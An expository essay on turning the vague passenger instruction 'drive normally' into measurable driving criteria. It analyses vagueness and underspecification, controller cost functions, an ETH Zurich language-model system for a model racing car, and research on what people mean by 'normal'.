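# Turning "drive normally" into criteria a machine can check

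## What an instruction like "drive normally" leaves open

An automated car that takes spoken instructions has to turn words into numbers, because the software that steers and brakes works only with numbers. The instruction "drive normally" gives no speed, following gap or lane position, and the car needs a value for each. On a city street with a limit of 50 km/h, for example, the car could hold 48 km/h, stay two seconds (about 27 m) behind the van ahead and keep to the middle of its lane. It could also hold 41 km/h, leave three and a half seconds (about 40 m) and run half a metre to the right of the middle, a little further from oncoming traffic. Most passengers would probably accept either as normal.

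The instruction is what the passenger says. The intent is the driving the passenger would accept as what they asked for. A criterion is a condition on recorded driving that a program can judge true or false. Unlike "drive normally", "average speed between 40 and 50 km/h" is a criterion.

Some recent systems leave this difficulty unresolved. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a passenger who is "feeling better now" tells the car it can drive normally, and the language model replies that it will drive "in a more responsive manner, allowing for quicker acceleration and steering". The system does adjust the numerical formula its controller minimises, but the passenger hears only another loose phrase. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system that reduces every request to "drive faster", "drive more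 carefully" or "stop", and asks the passenger to confirm before it acts. "Drive normally" matches none of the three, and a passenger who confirms "more carefully" has still not specified how much more carefully the car should drive.

### Ambiguous, vague and underspecified

An instruction is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a driver who asks "Do I turn left?" and a passenger who answers "Right." The passenger meant either "correct" or "turn right", and the driver can find out which by asking one more question. "Normally" may also be ambiguous, since it could refer to how people usually drive or how they ought to.

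A vague instruction has no sharp boundary. "Don't follow so closely" plainly rules out a gap of 5 m at 50 km/h and plainly allows one of 50 m, but some gaps in between are neither clearly close nor clearly not. The passenger cannot settle these cases by explaining what they meant, because the ordinary meaning of the words contains no exact figure. Somebody has to stipulate a threshold, and some thresholds are better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a threshold placed among the borderline cases preserves more of ordinary usage than one placed among the clear cases.

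German traffic law shows what this takes. It requires a distance that is "generally" "large enough" to stop behind the vehicle ahead, even if that vehicle brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that checks a language model's driving decisions, replaces "large enough" with a formula:

gap = v²/(2a) − u²/(2b) + v·t

Here v is the car's own speed, u the speed of the vehicle ahead, a and b the hardest braking each can manage, and t the reaction time. The gap must be at least the car's braking distance, minus that of the vehicle ahead, plus the distance the car covers before it starts to brake. If both travel at 20 m/s and brake equally hard, the first two terms cancel, and the gap comes to 20 m for a reaction time of one second and 6 m for 0.3 seconds. The formula is exact, but choosing the values of a, b and t still takes judgement.

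"Generally" is hard to define this way. A paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) writes the rule twice, once to report only sure compliance and once to report only sure violation. Part of the condition for the violation version is that neither vehicle belongs to a convoy and the speed is above 10 m/s. A drive that satisfies neither version gets no verdict. This seems right for a borderline case, but the limits of what counts as borderline are also stipulated numbers.

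An underspecified instruction fits several different criteria without determining which one applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of someone with three sisters who says they will visit "one of my sisters". The meaning is clear, but the speaker hasn't specified which sister. Similarly, "Take me to the station" doesn't specify the route when two roads lead there. "Drive normally" leaves out much more. In *Being good (at driving)* (2025), Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, most of them at the robotaxi company Waymo, describe three levels of driving decision: operational (speed, lane position, separation from other vehicles), tactical (whether and when to overtake or change lanes) and strategic (which route to take). "Drive normally" explicitly settles none of these decisions. A programmer can't simply look up the missing values, because Fraade-Blanar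 and colleagues find no consensus on which characteristics of driving are best, and add that the answer changes with circumstances.

Papers on driving use these words loosely. *Vision and Language* (2026) describes "right here" and "over there" as clear to a human but ambiguous to a model. A philosopher would call them context-sensitive, since each has one meaning but refers to different places on different occasions. *ICR-Drive* (2026) uses "ambiguity" for a test that removes the qualifiers from an instruction, which is underspecification in the sense used here. Of all the rewordings in the study, this one caused the largest drops in route completion for both driving agents.

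A human driver fills such gaps from experience, and language models sometimes do too. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 60 requirements across three text tasks, leaving some requirements out of each prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. For conditional requirements, which apply only in certain situations, the figure was 22.9%. Much of normal driving is conditional (move over if there is a cyclist), so the lower figure may be the better guide, although text tasks are weak evidence about cars. Large drops in compliance after a model update were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones, so a passenger who was happy with "drive normally" could get different driving after a software update.

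Consistent behaviour does not show that the instruction was clear, either. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) reports a system that gave the same answer every time on 138 English and Chinese commands, including driving styles, and blocked all 23 unsafe requests without blocking a safe one. Those results are useful for a car, but *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) found that models can also be consistent when the instruction is unclear. Coding models, sampled ten times on each underspecified task, wrote programs with indistinguishable behaviour on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks. On those tasks, the models had settled on one reading, and their output gave no sign that others existed.

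### Two sets of drives

The intent is the set of possible drives along that street that the passenger would accept. The drives that pass the criterion form a second set, and the criterion is right when the two sets are the same. A drive that passes although the passenger would object to it is a false acceptance, and one that fails although the passenger would accept it is a false rejection.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, use the same picture for computer programs. They call a specification "sound" if it admits nothing unintended and "complete" if it admits everything intended. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, swaps the two terms, so it is clearer to name the errors instead.

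Suppose the criterion requires an average speed of 40 to 50 km/h and a lateral deviation (the car's sideways distance from its reference line, here the middle of the lane) of no more than 0.5 m. Ten imagined drives might come out like this:

| Drive | Average speed (km/h) | Greatest lateral deviation (m) | What happened | Passenger | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 0.1 | Empty street | Accepts | Pass |
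| 2 | 45 | 0.2 | Light traffic | Accepts | Pass |
| 3 | 42 | 0.2 | Rain | Accepts | Pass |
| 4 | 47 | 0.3 | Light traffic | Accepts | Pass |
| 5 | 36 | 0.2 | Slowed for children near the kerb | Accepts | Fail |
| 6 | 44 | 0.8 | Moved over for a cyclist | Accepts | Fail |
| 7 | 46 | 0.2 | Followed a van at 6 m | Objects | Pass |
| 8 | 28 | 0.2 | Crawled along an empty street | Objects | Fail |
| 9 | 63 | 0.3 | Broke the speed limit | Objects | Fail |
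| 10 | 45 | 0.6 | Wove from side to side | Objects | Fail |

The criterion wrongly rejects two of the six acceptable drives and wrongly accepts one of the four objectionable ones. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) recommends that software testers report the two corresponding fractions together, because a test can catch many faults simply by rejecting permitted behaviour as well. For example, a criterion that failed all ten drives would have no false acceptances, but it would wrongly reject all six acceptable drives.

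The three mistakes need different fixes. Drive 5 failed because the speed floor was too high, and lowering it to 35 km/h passes drive 5 while still failing drive 8. Changing the limit on greatest deviation can't fix the mistake on drive 6. The car in drive 6 moved over for a cyclist and strayed further than the weaving car in drive 10, so any limit that passes drive 6 also passes drive 10. Telling them apart requires another measure, such as how often the car crosses the middle of the lane. Drive 7 passes because the criterion doesn't include following distance. Even a criterion that judged all ten drives correctly would have been shown to work only on those ten.

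Criteria that are too loose seem to be a more common problem in software than criteria that are too strict. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of 83 studies of automatically generated test criteria, counts 38 that report criteria too weak to catch faults and 11 that report criteria so strict that they reject correct behaviour. The review cautions that how often studies report a failure may not match how often it happens. Lahiri describes a loose criterion that expert reviewers had rated "strong". It was meant to define the elements that two lists share, but it required only that every element of the result appear in both lists, with no repeats. An empty result meets that requirement even when the lists share elements. Similarly, a parked car meets a driving criterion made up only of upper limits.

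Only the passenger knows the intended set, so Lahiri and Dai and colleagues both conclude that no program can check by itself whether the two sets match. Even the passenger may not know the intended set completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Charles Sanders Peirce's 1902 account of vagueness, in which some cases stay open because "the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate". The two-set picture assumes a yes or no for every drive, but a real passenger would have no definite answer for some drives.

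### The quantities a car can measure

*Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (Baumann, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the position of a model car at ETH Zurich by two numbers, the distance s along a reference line and the lateral deviation d from it. The rate at which s changes is the car's speed along the road, and the rate at which d changes is its lateral speed. If the car points slightly away from the line, its lateral speed is its total speed times the sine of the angle between its heading and the line. At 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), an error of two degrees gives a lateral speed of roughly 0.5 m/s, enough to carry a car 1.8 m wide from the middle of a 3.5 m lane to the edge in under two seconds.

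Lateral oscillation is repeated movement from one side of the line to the other. Suppose a car weaves smoothly 0.6 m to each side, completing a full cycle every four seconds. When it crosses the line, its lateral deviation d is zero, but its lateral speed is at its peak of about 0.9 m/s. A single reading of d at that instant would be the same as for a car that stays exactly on the line.

Acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, including in braking and in bends. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. A car that goes from no braking to 2 m/s² in half a second has a jerk of 4 m/s³, and passengers feel a jolt. Reaching the same braking over two seconds gives a jerk of 1 m/s³. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues cite work that assesses smoothness by how far a driver keeps jerk down, which makes jerk a proxy, a measurable substitute for something nobody can measure directly. They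 also mention the rate of rapid acceleration or deceleration as a proxy for defensive driving, but describe it as only part of the assessment.

### From words to wheels

The full path runs from the instruction to a criterion, from the criterion to a cost function or a set of limits, from there to a controller, and from the controller to motion. The controller is the program that sets steering, acceleration and braking. A common type, the model predictive controller, works out the cheapest sequence of movements for the next few moments, carries out the beginning of it, and then plans again from the car's new position. "Cheapest" refers to the cost function. The one that Baumann and colleagues print has, for each planned moment, essentially this form:

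cost = A·d² + B·(v − v₀)² + C·φ² + penalties on steering changes and acceleration

Here v₀ is the target speed, φ is the error in the car's heading, and A, B and C are weights that somebody has to choose. With A and B both at 1, being half a metre off the line adds 0.25 to the total and being 2 m/s below the target speed adds 4, so the plan with the lowest total will tend to let the car drift rather than slow down. With A at 40, the half metre adds 10, so the plan with the lowest total will tend to slow the car down to keep it on the line.

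Unlike a weight, a limit such as a maximum speed of 14 m/s excludes every faster plan, however well that plan does on other criteria. A heavy penalty on deviation makes deviations of half a metre rare but still allows them, so a weighted term in a cost function does not exactly reproduce a criterion with a threshold. Writing the threshold in as a limit can also exclude useful plans. A car that may never leave the middle of its lane by more than 0.5 m cannot make drive 6, and the cyclist gets less room.

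Some systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward function is the formula the program maximises, in effect a cost function with the sign reversed. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* describes a controller of this kind, which receives the passenger's whole request as a 0, a 1 or a 2.

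Other systems turn the instruction into driving with no explicit criterion in between. One example is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and text and outputs driving actions. *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that passenger instructions fed into such a model measurably change the planned path, and that phrasing and clarity affect the result. Nobody can read from the network what speed range "normally" corresponds to, but an engineer can still write a separate criterion and check the resulting drives against it.

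A criterion can be used to check driving or to produce it. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) observed in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* that a traffic rule needs formalising before engineers can build it into a planner or monitor it in tests. A check after the event has the whole recording and can average over the trip, while a controller has to act before it is known whether the van ahead will brake. Mistakes also matter more in a controller. A faulty check misjudges a drive that would have happened anyway, but a faulty criterion inside a controller shapes every drive, and a program that searches for the best score may settle on exactly the drives the criterion wrongly accepts.

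The natural order is to decide what "drive normally" means, choose which quantities to measure, set the numbers, combine them into one rule that holds over time, and then test the rule against what people meant.

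## One complete translation: a model car told to "Drive normally!"

Baumann and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and Zhejiang University, built a system that translates the instruction "Drive normally!" into control of a one-tenth-scale racing car. They report the numbers at nearly every step, so readers can follow one translation from start to finish. The car laps a closed track with a wall on each side. Its model predictive controller follows a racing line, the path round the track with the least curvature, so the lateral deviation d here is the distance from that line, not from the middle of a lane.

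Two language-model modules sit above the controller. The decision module (DecisionxLLM) receives the instruction, about two seconds of vehicle data and some written hints about the car. It either lets the car carry on or writes a sentence describing what should change. The control module (MPCxLLM) converts that sentence into new weights and limits for the controller. The decision module can then check fresh data against the same instruction.

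### The hints that stand in for "normal"

A general-purpose language model has no way of knowing that 1 m/s is slow for this particular car. The designers put such facts into a text file of short hints. For each instruction, a program searches the file for the most similar entries and adds them to the model's prompt, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. Boyle, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *RobotxR1*, a follow-up from the same ETH group, count eleven hints, of which the program retrieves five at a time. The two papers together print eight:

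| Quantity | Hint |
|---|---|
| Speed along the line | Usually 5 to 7 m/s, unless the person specifies otherwise |
| Speed along the line | Close to 0 m/s means the car has stopped |
| Speed or position along the line | A negative speed, or a position that keeps falling, means the car is reversing |
| Lateral speed | Above 0.5 m/s is high |
| Distance to a wall | Below 0.4 m is close |
| Lateral deviation | Beyond 0.3 m is off the racing line |
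| Lateral deviation over time | Swings from one side to the other beyond 0.3 m are oscillation |
| Lateral deviation and lateral speed | Oscillation under 0.3 m or under 0.5 m/s is negligible |

None of these eight hints contains the word "normal". The closest word is "usually", in the hint about speed, so the language model has to connect the hints to normal driving itself. Baumann and colleagues say the hints define normal driving as little lateral oscillation, safe clearance from the walls and sufficient speed.

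Since the program retrieves only five of the eleven hints, the definition the model works from also depends on the search. If the hint about walls isn't among the five retrieved, the model has to judge clearance without a number. The hints can also conflict, because a small but quick swing counts as both high lateral speed and negligible oscillation.

The figures are specific to this car and this track. A clearance of 0.4 m beside a one-tenth-scale car corresponds to 4 m beside a full-size one, and 5 to 7 m/s is only 18 to 25 km/h. Boyle and colleagues write that moving the system to a full-size car would be as simple as editing the speed hint in the text file. That seems optimistic, since the figures for walls, deviation and lateral speed would need to change too. Still, an engineer can read and correct every number without retraining anything, which is an advantage over a vision-language-action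 model.

### The printed example

The paper illustrates the decision module with four samples covering two seconds:

| Quantity | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position along the line (m) | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
| Lateral deviation d (m) | −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.65 | 0.61 |
| Speed along the line (m/s) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Lateral speed (m/s) | 1.2 | −1.2 | 1.21 | −1.2 |
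| Distance to left wall (m) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance to right wall (m) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A separate entry records that the car has not crashed.

The model compares the readings with the hints. The speed is a fifth of the lowest usual speed. The deviation changes sign at every sample and reaches twice the 0.3 m in the hint, so the car is oscillating. The lateral speed is more than double the figure for "high", and the right wall is well under 0.4 m away. The car has neither crashed nor gone into reverse, but the model classifies its driving as not normal and selects a change in behaviour. The correction is to drive at 5 to 7 m/s, oscillate less and stay closer to the centreline.

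Speed is the only part of that correction with a number. A car that cut its swings from 0.6 m to 0.55 m would have reduced its oscillation, as asked, but would still count as oscillating under the hint. The centreline is also a puzzling target, because the hints measure deviation from the racing line. In the paper's simulations, a car on the default settings, which follow the racing line, was typically about 0.7 m from the centreline, so a controller that took the correction literally could move the car away from the racing line.

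The readings look made up for illustration rather than recorded from a drive. The car advances 3 m in at most two seconds while its speed reads about 1 m/s, and the distances to the walls stay fixed while it swings more than a metre from side to side. These inconsistencies don't change the verdict, since every relevant reading misses its threshold by a wide margin. The wide margins also make the example easy. A car at 4.8 m/s with swings of 0.25 m would be a harder test, and the printed hints contain no rule for how many near misses add up to abnormal driving.

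### From a sentence to controller settings

The control module's prompt contains the decision module's correction, the controller's cost function and a list of eleven settings that the model may change:

| Setting | Permitted range | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on speed error | 0 to 2 | 10 |
| Weight on lateral deviation | 0 to 100 | 20 |
| Weight on heading error | 0 to 100 | 7 |
| Weight on acceleration | 0 to 1 | 0.01 |
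| Weight on fast steering changes | 0 to 100 | 0.1 |
| Greatest lateral acceleration (m/s²) | 0 to 20 | 10 |
| Lowest acceleration (m/s²) | −20 to 0 | −5 |
| Highest acceleration (m/s²) | 0 to 20 | 5 |
| Lowest speed (m/s) | −2 to 5 | 1 |
| Highest speed (m/s) | −1 to 10 | 5 |
| Safety margin at the track edge (m) | 0 to 1 | 0.45 |

(The first row must contain a misprint, as its default lies outside its range.)

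This module has its own file of eleven written pieces of driving advice. One is to set a negative minimum speed for reversing. Another is to set a low limit on lateral acceleration for a gentle ride and a higher one for an aggressive ride. The two papers print five of the entries, none of which covers normal driving. The model outputs a list of setting names and new values, and a program passes these to the controller.

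In a printed example, the instruction is "Reverse the car!" and the model sets both the lowest and the highest speed to −1 m/s, so the controller has to reverse. In the same reply, the model sets the margin at the track boundary to 0.1 m, below the listed default of 0.45 m. Baumann and colleagues describe their design as preserving the safety and constraint guarantees of conventional model predictive control. This is true in that the controller still plans within its limits, but a language model now sets some of those limits.

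The researchers tested the control module in simulation on four instructions with measurable results, and compared each run with the default settings. They used the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error along the lap. When the instruction was to hold 1.25 m/s, the default settings gave an error of 1.6 m/s. Qwen2.5-7b, a model small enough to run on the car, reduced this to 0.4 m/s when it had both the written entries and extra training. When told to keep as far from the walls as possible, it reduced the distance from the centreline from 0.7 to 0.4 m. The other two instructions were to reverse and to "Reduce jerkyness!", and the researchers scored the latter by acceleration rather than jerk.

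The improvement averaged 52.2% across the four instructions, against 0.5% for the same model with neither aid. The paper advises caution about the absolute values because results vary between repeated runs. It uses these instructions because a program could score them. "Drive normally!" is not among them, so the 52.2% is evidence that the module can follow a specific request, but little evidence of how it handles a loose one.

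### What the accuracy test measures

The decision module had a separate test, with 200 recordings of the car's state and eight commands. Boyle and colleagues explain that the recordings come in groups of 25, one group for each behaviour. The model has to judge every recording against every command, which makes 1,600 yes-or-no answers. (The percentages for two of the commands fit 184 and 192 recordings better than 200, so the real total may be slightly lower.)

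The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model that needs an internet connection, and for Qwen2.5-7b. The average covers all eight commands, five of which appear here.

| Model | Average | Speed | Close to wall | Oscillating | Stopped | Racing line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.68 | 77.5 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 87.5 | 81 |
| GPT-4o with hints | 92.48 | 96 | 98 | 85.5 | 84 | 95.5 |
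| Qwen2.5-7b | 77.75 | 71.5 | 71 | 84 | 89.5 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7b with hints | 82.47 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 84 | 90.5 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7b with hints and fine-tuning | 87.32 | 81 | 78.5 | 86 | 95.5 | 88.5 |

The hints helped GPT-4o a lot with walls, which makes sense because "close" doesn't specify a distance until a hint supplies one. The gain on speed is harder to explain. The speed command may be "Drive faster than 3 m/s!", which the paper quotes and which already includes a threshold. On oscillation, GPT-4o gained only five points and Qwen2.5-7b gained nothing, although half the printed hints concern sideways movement. GPT-4o also became slightly worse at recognising a stopped car.

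Fine-tuning means further training on examples of the task. GPT-4o, given the hints, answered 626 questions about simulated drives, and the smaller model was trained on those answers. The numbers were varied at random so that the model would learn to apply whatever figures a hint contained instead of memorising one set. Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7b's average by almost five points but did not change its score on walls. Neither hints nor fine-tuning helps every model. Google's Gemma2-9b scored 82.02% on its own, 81.26% with hints and 73.69% with both.

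Baumann and colleagues chose commands for which a program could determine the correct answer by classifying each recording from predefined characteristics. For "Reverse the car!", for instance, the program checks whether the speed is negative. The 92.48% is therefore the rate at which GPT-4o agreed with the designers' definitions, not with passengers' opinions. If the labelling rules use the same thresholds as the hints, which seems likely, then the hints also give the model part of the rules used to grade it. Some of the gain would come from that rather than from a better understanding of driving.

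The choice of commands also limits the test. The closest of the quoted commands to "Drive normally!" is "Normal driving on the racing line", which specifies the line to measure from. For a command like this, the labelling program is already a criterion, and an engineer could run it instead of the language model. The reason to use a language model is to handle instructions that nobody has written a rule for, and a test with computed labels has to leave those out.

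An average also doesn't show the balance between false acceptances and false rejections. For each command, 25 recordings show the behaviour it names and 175 come from the other groups. If none of those 175 also satisfied the command, a program that always answered "no" would score 87.5%, slightly above the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7b. The behaviours do overlap (a car following the racing line is also driving forward), so the program would actually score lower. But unless the two kinds of error are listed separately, it's hard to tell how well a model that scores 87% recognises the behaviours.

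Boyle and colleagues then trained smaller models by rewarding each answer that matched the computed label. The score of a model with three billion parameters rose from 83.78% to 86.82%, nearly level with the larger Qwen2.5-7b. This reward trains a model towards the designers' definitions, whether or not passengers would share them.

### Recovering from a crash

The most impressive demonstration was on the physical car, with Qwen2.5-7b running on board. The car had hit a wall and was stuck when it received the instruction "Drive normally!".

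The first readings showed a car almost motionless, 0.15 m from the right wall, with the crash indicator on. The decision module classified this as abnormal driving and called for the car to reverse back to the racing line. It also described the lateral speed as high and suggested the car was oscillating, although the readings were below 0.1 m/s and the hint sets the threshold for "high" at 0.5 m/s. The authors acknowledge the mistake, which didn't affect the decision. The control module then set the speed limits to −2 and −1 m/s, so the controller could only plan to back up.

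The second set of readings came in before the car had pulled free, and the decision module correctly chose to continue reversing. In the first round, its prompt had told the model to check whether the car was doing what the human wanted, but now the model had to check whether the car was doing "what it needs to ensure recovery". The new wording partly explains the correct choice, since it indicated that a recovery was under way.

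By the third round, the crash indicator was off and the car was rolling slowly backwards. The decision module output an instruction to stop reversing and resume normal driving. The control module set both the minimum and maximum speeds to 1.5 m/s and raised the weights on lateral deviation and heading error to 100, their maximum.

Fixed thresholds would have handled this badly. The hints don't include reversing in normal driving, and a program that only compared the speed with the usual range would have commanded 5 m/s forwards, into the wall. The language model chose to reverse first so that the car could return to normal driving, even though it had misread one of its inputs. Its decision is therefore more encouraging than the explanation that came with it.

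### Three different normal speeds

The car "resumed normal driving" at 1.5 m/s, less than a third of the lowest speed in the hint. In the worked example, the decision module had treated a speed of about 1 m/s as a fault. A slow restart after a crash is sensible, and a passenger might well prefer it, but nothing in the new settings would raise the speed later. The car would stay at 1.5 m/s until the decision module checked again and flagged the speed as a fault.

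The default settings don't match the hint either. Their highest speed is 5 m/s, which is only the bottom of the hint's 5 to 7 m/s range. In one run on the physical car, the instructions were to drive smoothly at 2 m/s, then to reverse, then to "Drive normal again". The model responded to the last instruction by restoring the defaults, which limit speed to between 1 and 5 m/s, and Boyle and colleagues describe the result as normal driving.

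Their simulations suggest that the gap is wider than the limits alone imply. On the evaluation track, the root-mean-square difference between the default car's speed and a target of −1 m/s was 5.44 m/s. At a forward speed v, that difference is v + 1, and its average can't exceed its root mean square. So the default car averaged at most about 4.4 m/s, which counts as slower than usual under the hint.

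The papers' listings show these mismatches, but the authors don't report them as failures. In the worked example the two modules would probably still work together, because the correction specifies 5 to 7 m/s and the control module may raise the maximum speed to 10 m/s. Trouble is more likely when the decision module asks only for "normal driving", as it did after the crash. The control module could then restore the defaults, the decision module could judge the car too slow, and the exchange could repeat. Storing the normal speed in one place for both modules to use would prevent this.

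### The published version, the code and the authors' caveats

The paper appeared in the proceedings of the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in June 2025, with the same headline results as the preprint. One of them, a gain in reasoning accuracy of "up to 10.45%", is in percentage points. It comes from a smaller model, Phi3-mini, whose accuracy rose from 72.15% to 82.60% with hints and fine-tuning.

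The public code, ForzaETH's *LLMxRobot*, now covers both papers. Users can run the accuracy test with or without the hints, or on a single command such as stopping, and can bypass the decision module. The instructions list no changes to the hints or their thresholds, but according to them, retrieving hints requires access to OpenAI's online service. The released version therefore seems to need an internet connection to retrieve the hints that define "normal", even though one of the project's aims was to run without the cloud.

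Baumann and colleagues list slowness as a limitation. On the car's computer, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7b took 5.5 seconds on average to produce an answer, and a car at 5 m/s covers about 28 m under its old settings in that time. A full correction needs an answer from each module. They add that the system may miss subtle or rapid behaviour. The crash log has five samples in two seconds, one every half second. A car that completed a full weave every half second would show the same lateral deviation in each sample, as if it were driving straight.

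The models receive the car's position and speed as text, but no camera images, so they would have trouble telling a car that weaves for no reason from one that steers around obstacles. The authors expect models that can take in images to do better, but the car's computer was not powerful enough to run one. They also report that the on-board models sometimes reason wrongly or choose inconsistent settings, and suggest retraining on more examples.

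## Deciding what "normal" means: usual driving, proper driving and the legal standard

For the model car, "normal" meant whatever its hints and default settings contained. On a public road the word has more possible meanings, because the car has other drivers around it, a traffic code to obey and a passenger with habits of her own. Take a shopping street with a 50 km/h limit, parked cars on both sides and a school about to let out. Four readings of "normal" could give four speeds (the figures are imaginary):

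| Reading of "normal" | Where the figure comes from | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| What most drivers do | The middle of the speeds on this street | 56 |
| What a good driver does | Room to stop if a child steps out | 38 |
| What this passenger is used to | Her own driving over the years | 46 |
| What this car does by default | The limit minus the manufacturer's margin | 48 |

The passenger's habit and the car's default both meet the earlier example criterion, an average speed of 40 to 50 km/h, but the typical driver and the good driver do not.

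Social philosophers distinguish empirical expectations, which are beliefs about how people will behave, from normative expectations, which are beliefs about how people ought to behave. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues apply both terms to driving. People expect other drivers to speed, yet they also believe drivers should keep to a safe speed anchored by the posted limit, so a "normal" speed could mean either. The word causes little trouble for infant car seats because the two expectations almost coincide. In a study cited in their paper, 98.8% of children under one were in a seat.

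*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) finds nothing in US traffic codes that justifies exceeding an absolute speed limit, even though human drivers do it routinely. Courts do accept a defence of necessity in some emergencies, but a car that copied the typical driver on the shopping street would break the law on most trips.

A car could learn a passenger's habits, but these may include driving that nobody should copy. A default is predictable, though it reflects an engineer's choice, and the passenger may not know what that choice was.

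### Normal for which drivers, and where

Even "what most drivers do" is undefined until someone specifies the drivers, the road and the conditions. Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, note that people judge a "large beetle" against other beetles and a "large planet" against other planets. Similarly, 50 km/h is slow for a motorway but very fast for a car park.

An average over all drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. *Better Than Whom?*, a Changing Lanes newsletter article about safety benchmarks, objects to comparing automated cars with the average driver for this reason, and describes two stricter comparisons. Waymo also uses an imaginary driver who is always attentive and never tired, while the safety researcher Phil Koopman argues for a "careful and competent" driver who adjusts to the context. Both proposals concern safety, but the choice of drivers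 also affects what counts as a normal speed or following gap.

Normal driving also varies with location and weather. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues note that a lane change that counts as an aggressive cut-off in one region may be expected, and even necessary, in another. Drivers also slow down in bad weather, so a year-round average speed would probably be a little too slow for a dry day and much too fast for snow.

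A narrow group therefore fits the situation better, but it leaves less data. An engineer may have thousands of recorded drives along the shopping street and only a dozen from wet afternoons at the end of the school day. When the group gets too small, she has to use figures from similar streets and decide which streets are similar.

### Between the average and the ideal

Bear and Knobe wanted to know whether people who call something normal mean the average, the ideal or some mixture. In their first study, they asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as hours of television watched in a day. About a third of the participants estimated the average amount, a third gave the ideal amount and a third gave the normal amount. These are six of the results:

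| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of TV per day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 |
| Hours of exercise per week | 5.37 | 7.31 | 6.77 |
| Lies told per week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 8.43 |
| Percentage of students who cheat on an exam | 34.64 | 3.50 | 15.97 |
| Minutes a doctor is late | 17.78 | 3.97 | 18.47 |
| Money cheated on taxes | 604.56 | 136.45 | 636.60 |

The normal amount lay between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities, or 70%, compared with the third that Bear and Knobe would expect by chance. They also fitted a statistical model that predicted the normal amount from the average, with a weight of 0.70, and the ideal, with a weight of 0.33. The average alone explained 93% of the variation, and adding the ideal raised this to 96%. The 93% partly reflects the mix of units, because sensible guesses are in the thousands for daily calories but in single figures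 for monthly computer crashes. Comparing the three amounts within each quantity gives better evidence that the normal amount is a mixture of the average and the ideal.

In another study, 542 people rated examples of categories such as grandmothers, salads and cars. Examples seemed more typical of their category when they were closer to the average, and also when they were closer to the ideal. In a further study, 101 people rated amounts from "very small" to "very large", and Bear and Knobe calculated the point at which an amount began to count as large. This point followed the average almost exactly, with a weight of 0.97 against 0.04 for the ideal. They suggest that the ideal may have had little effect because participants saw only amounts centred on the average. If the weak effect is real, though, a passenger asked "Are we going fast?" would compare the speed with the average, while one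 asked "Is this a normal speed?" would also consider how people should drive.

None of this shows that the ideal causes the shift, so the last experiment used an invented hunting tool called a "stagnar". The researchers showed 302 people drawings of 100 stagnars for one second each, with a letter grade for how well each one worked. Some participants saw mostly short stagnars and others mostly long ones, and the researchers picked the best length at random for each person. Participants then moved a slider to produce a normal stagnar or, in a control group, an average one. Both the average length and the best length influenced the length participants chose as normal. The best length didn't pull the control group's answers towards it, so participants weren't simply misremembering the average.

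However, average and ideal together explained only 15% of the variation in the answers, and 47% of the normal stagnars fell between the two. In a companion experiment that used "large" and "small" instead of "normal", the researchers found no significant effect of the ideal when they checked the data after 150 participants. They then recruited more people, and the effect appeared. They disclose this and report a correction for it, but the companion result deserves less confidence.

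Bear and Knobe cite a supporting experiment by Wysocki (2016), in which participants rated a student's political opinions as more normal when they thought the opinions were more common, and also when they approved of them more. In *The Average Isn't Normal*, Knobe (2022) goes further and argues that people ordinarily think in terms of this mixed notion, so it is science's use of plain averages that needs explaining.

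None of the 20 quantities concerned driving. If speed behaves like television, people on the shopping street would put the normal speed somewhere between 38 and 56 km/h. But speeding is also a common form of rule-breaking, and it's hard to know which of the two other forms in the table it resembles. The normal rate of exam cheating was less than half the average rate, while the normal amount of tax cheating was slightly above the average. The first study also compared the answers of different groups, so it doesn't show that any one person's idea of normal lies between what she considers average and what she considers ideal. A passenger who gives the instruction may have a different idea of normal, since she has to ride in the car.

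### Two model drivers in a UN regulation

Vehicle regulators have a similar problem with "competent and careful human driver", the standard an automated car has to meet. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) interprets "careful" as timely awareness of risk and "competent" as excellent driving ability, which is clearest in critical situations. It also warns that an automated car that drives too carefully is less useful as transport.

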